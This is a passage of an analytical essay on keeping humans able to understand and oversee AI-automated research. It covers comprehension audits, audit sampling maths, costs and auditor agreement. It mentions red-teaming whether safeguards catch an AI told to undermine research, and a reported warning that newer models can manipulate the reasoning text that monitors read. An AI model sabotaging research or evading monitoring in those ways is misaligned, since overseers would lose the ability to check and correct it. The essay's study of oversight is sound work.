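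Article 14 does not say how much the overseer must understand. A company could show compliance with a checklist that records a training course and a stop button, or it could observe overseers at work and count the errors they catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* describes both approaches. The experiments on approval suggest that only the second would reveal much, because people who can refuse a dangerous command often approve it. Article 14 also concerns the use of high-risk systems, so it would not generally require anyone at an AI laboratory to understand the code that trains a model.

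*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, 2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, proposes measures for laboratories. In "oversight red-teaming", a laboratory tests whether its safeguards would catch an AI system told to undermine the research. In a retrospective, the laboratory records how severe each past defect was, how long it took to find, and how much review the work had received from people and from AI.

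Bodkin and colleagues object that the first measure mainly tests automated safeguards rather than people, that the second gives results after the damage is done, and that neither has a threshold at which the laboratory must stop. The last objection is the strongest. But red-teaming directly tests whether oversight works, while understanding is only one contributor to it, so a laboratory that had to choose between red-teaming and measuring understanding might learn more from red-teaming.

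### A comprehension audit, step by step

Bodkin and colleagues want laboratories to test people's understanding directly and to stop work if it is inadequate. Their comprehension audit resembles a thesis defence. It examines a *contribution*, a piece of work with one purpose, such as a new training recipe, which may include many pull requests. The audit goes as follows:

1. **Selection.** Independent auditors with access to the laboratory's code and plans choose a contribution. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have thinned out.
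2. **Preparation.** The auditors study the code, the experiments and the record of decisions without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about the work, but they have to understand it well enough to conduct the examination themselves.
3. **Notice.** They schedule a meeting soon enough that people who don't understand the work have no time to catch up. If the meeting does not take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.
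4. **Oral examination.** For perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use tools to find and display things, but not to analyse them or compose answers. They have to say so if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work.
5. **Grading.** The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team needs a thorough understanding of its design, code and process, and a good familiarity with its findings. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole knows.
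6. **Halt.** After a failure, the laboratory stops releasing or using anything that depends on the contribution until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. The halt stays in force during an appeal. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release and oblige it to withdraw earlier releases.

At least one contributor must have an adequate answer to each important question, but no one person has to know everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) similarly defines collective understanding as a group's ability to find and combine what its members know, and to keep doing so when members leave. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to recover the knowledge of an expert who has left.

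In a fictional example, a team leader clearly explains how a program ranks trained models and why it uses a combined score. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early. The leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see the code, and a colleague finds that the program fills in the median instead. Nobody knows whether an untested model has ever won, so the team fails, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the tests had passed. A recorded talk like those STOC requires would probably not have revealed the gap, because the leader's first answers were good.

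No laboratory has yet made its work depend on such an audit, as far as Bodkin and colleagues know. Other fields have precedents, such as the examinations that nuclear reactor operators must pass. Engineers understand reactors well, so those examiners have clearer standards to apply.

### How many audits a laboratory needs

Auditors cannot examine everything, but they can detect a widespread problem from a small sample. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors choose one at random, it passes with probability 1 − f. If they choose *n*, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one failure with probability *q*, they need

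1 − (1 − f)ⁿ ≥ q

which is the same as

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 1 − q

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≤ ln(1 − q). Since ln(1 − f) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − f)

With a failure rate of 25% and a target of 99%, this is ln 0.01 / ln 0.75, or 16.01. The auditors therefore need 17 audits, although 16 would fall short by only a few thousandths of a percentage point. The last row of this table extends the calculation to a rarer problem:

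| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes that the auditors choose contributions at random and always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only half the time, a true rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. If they take all 17 contributions from two teams, they may learn a lot about those teams but nothing about the rest.

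A clean result can also be misleading. If 10% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would still find no failures about one time in six. Random audits are also poorly suited to finding one dangerous piece of work. If one contribution out of 1,000 contained a deliberate flaw, the auditors would have a 1.7% chance of selecting it, and the flaw still might not come up in the meeting. Using warning signs to choose what to audit could improve those odds, but random audits mainly show whether people in general have stopped understanding their work.

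### Cost and delay

For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, plus the work of giving the auditors access. At $100 an hour, those hours would cost $115,000, or about $5,200 per audit. Experts on frontier AI cost far more, but even at $500 an hour the total would be $575,000, which is small for a company training frontier models.

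A halt could cost far more than the audit. At a 10% failure rate, 22 audits would produce about two failures, and each could delay a release or a training run. The delay is partly intended, since a test with no consequences would be easy to ignore. But a laboratory that stops while its competitors continue has a strong reason to make the next audit easier. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an outside body select and oversee the auditors, and that the law eventually require audits of every leading laboratory. That would spread the delays more evenly, though few independent experts can do the work.

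Lin and colleagues answer the complaint about delay differently. They think small interventions in ordinary work, such as asking people to state their assumptions before they see the AI's answer, can preserve a good deal of understanding. They would use these only when the work is new, uncertain or high-stakes, because people who encounter them everywhere start typing anything to get past the question.

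### Cramming, and the risk of being picked

A team could study its work just before meeting the auditors. Short notice makes this harder. The auditors also ask what people understood when they approved the work, not only what they know now, and can compare the answers with records from that time. Follow-up questions expose people who have memorised a summary.

Cramming would do some good, because a team that studies its program for two days learns more about it. But this helps only with the contributions that auditors pick. If a laboratory produces 1,000 contributions a quarter and audits 17 at random, a researcher responsible for five of the 1,000 has about an 8% chance of facing an audit. The proposal also forbids punishing individuals, so that people will admit what they don't know. That rule is sensible, but it leaves each researcher with only a weak reason to prepare.

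Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people more careful. They cite Mosier and colleagues' experiment on airline pilots, but making those pilots more accountable had no significant effect. Managers may respond to audits more strongly than researchers, since a failed audit stops their releases.

### Whether auditors would agree

"Adequate understanding" is vague, so two auditors might set the threshold differently. Lin and colleagues reply that they left it abstract on purpose because each field has to define what its people must know. Bodkin and colleagues provide some of that definition through written standards for each grade, and they use a second fictional case to show the boundary of a pass.

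In that example, the engineer got a strange result from an evaluation, ran it again and reported only the second run. The engineer could list three possible causes and explain why the team had not investigated them, but could not justify leaving out the first result. Bodkin and colleagues pass the engineer because the mistake was one of scientific judgement and the engineer could discuss it. The example makes the objection look stronger, because another auditor could reasonably say that someone who cannot justify leaving out a result does not understand the analysis.

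The pilot would measure the problem by having auditors grade separately and aiming for at least 90% agreement. That target may be too easy, because two auditors who each passed 95% of the topics and chose the failures at random would still agree about 90.5% of the time. Counting how often they agree about the failures would be more informative. Including some work that its own team had deliberately never studied would also help, because the right grade would be clear in advance.

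### Leaving the rest to AI

Many engineers would reject the premise that people should understand the code. In their view, people decide what to build and judge the results, and AI checks everything in between. Tibo Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, comes close to this view in an interview that Long Yue summarised in Chinese for Wallstreetcn. He says that once people agree on what a component must do and which rules it must obey, they need not care much about what happens inside. OpenAI runs an automatic security check on every pull request and blocks those that fail. Sottiaux calls the company's review models superhuman at finding errors, and would keep human discussion for the purpose of a change and whether it is worth making.

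There is a good case for relying on AI review. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If 5 in 1,000 changes contain a serious fault and an AI reviewer catches 90% of them, one fault gets through every 2,000 changes. Human reviewers would struggle to match that even if they had time to read everything. Most people also rely on compilers and many other tools without knowing how they work.

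One reply is that laboratories cannot yet show that the AI checks are good enough. Bodkin and colleagues would require human understanding until a laboratory can make a strong, documented argument that its system is safe without it. Fortune (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, about one important check, in which developers monitor the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Newer models can manipulate that text, and sometimes complete complex tasks without producing any. Pachocki wrote that the ability to rely on this method "is progressively diminishing". This shows that a check can get worse as models improve, though it does not discredit AI code review, which examines the finished code instead of the reasoning.

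Lin and colleagues reply that more reliable AI leaves people less prepared for the failures that remain. Bainbridge made the same argument. It depends on people having to deal with those failures, so someone who expects AI to handle the emergencies too has no reason to accept it.

A more basic difficulty is that code also produces the "results". In the fictional laboratory, people understood that the goal was to pick the best and safest model, and they could read the final ranking, but the ranking was wrong because of how the program filled in missing scores. Anyone who judges only by results has to know how the numbers were produced, at least for the few that decide which model to keep or release.

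A team could leave most of its code to agents and still study the parts that measure success, along with the evidence that its AI reviewers catch faults planted to test them. This requires much less reading than the whole program would. An auditor could ask the team which kinds of fault its AI reviewers miss, how it found out, and what it would do if the reviewers and the program were wrong in the same way.
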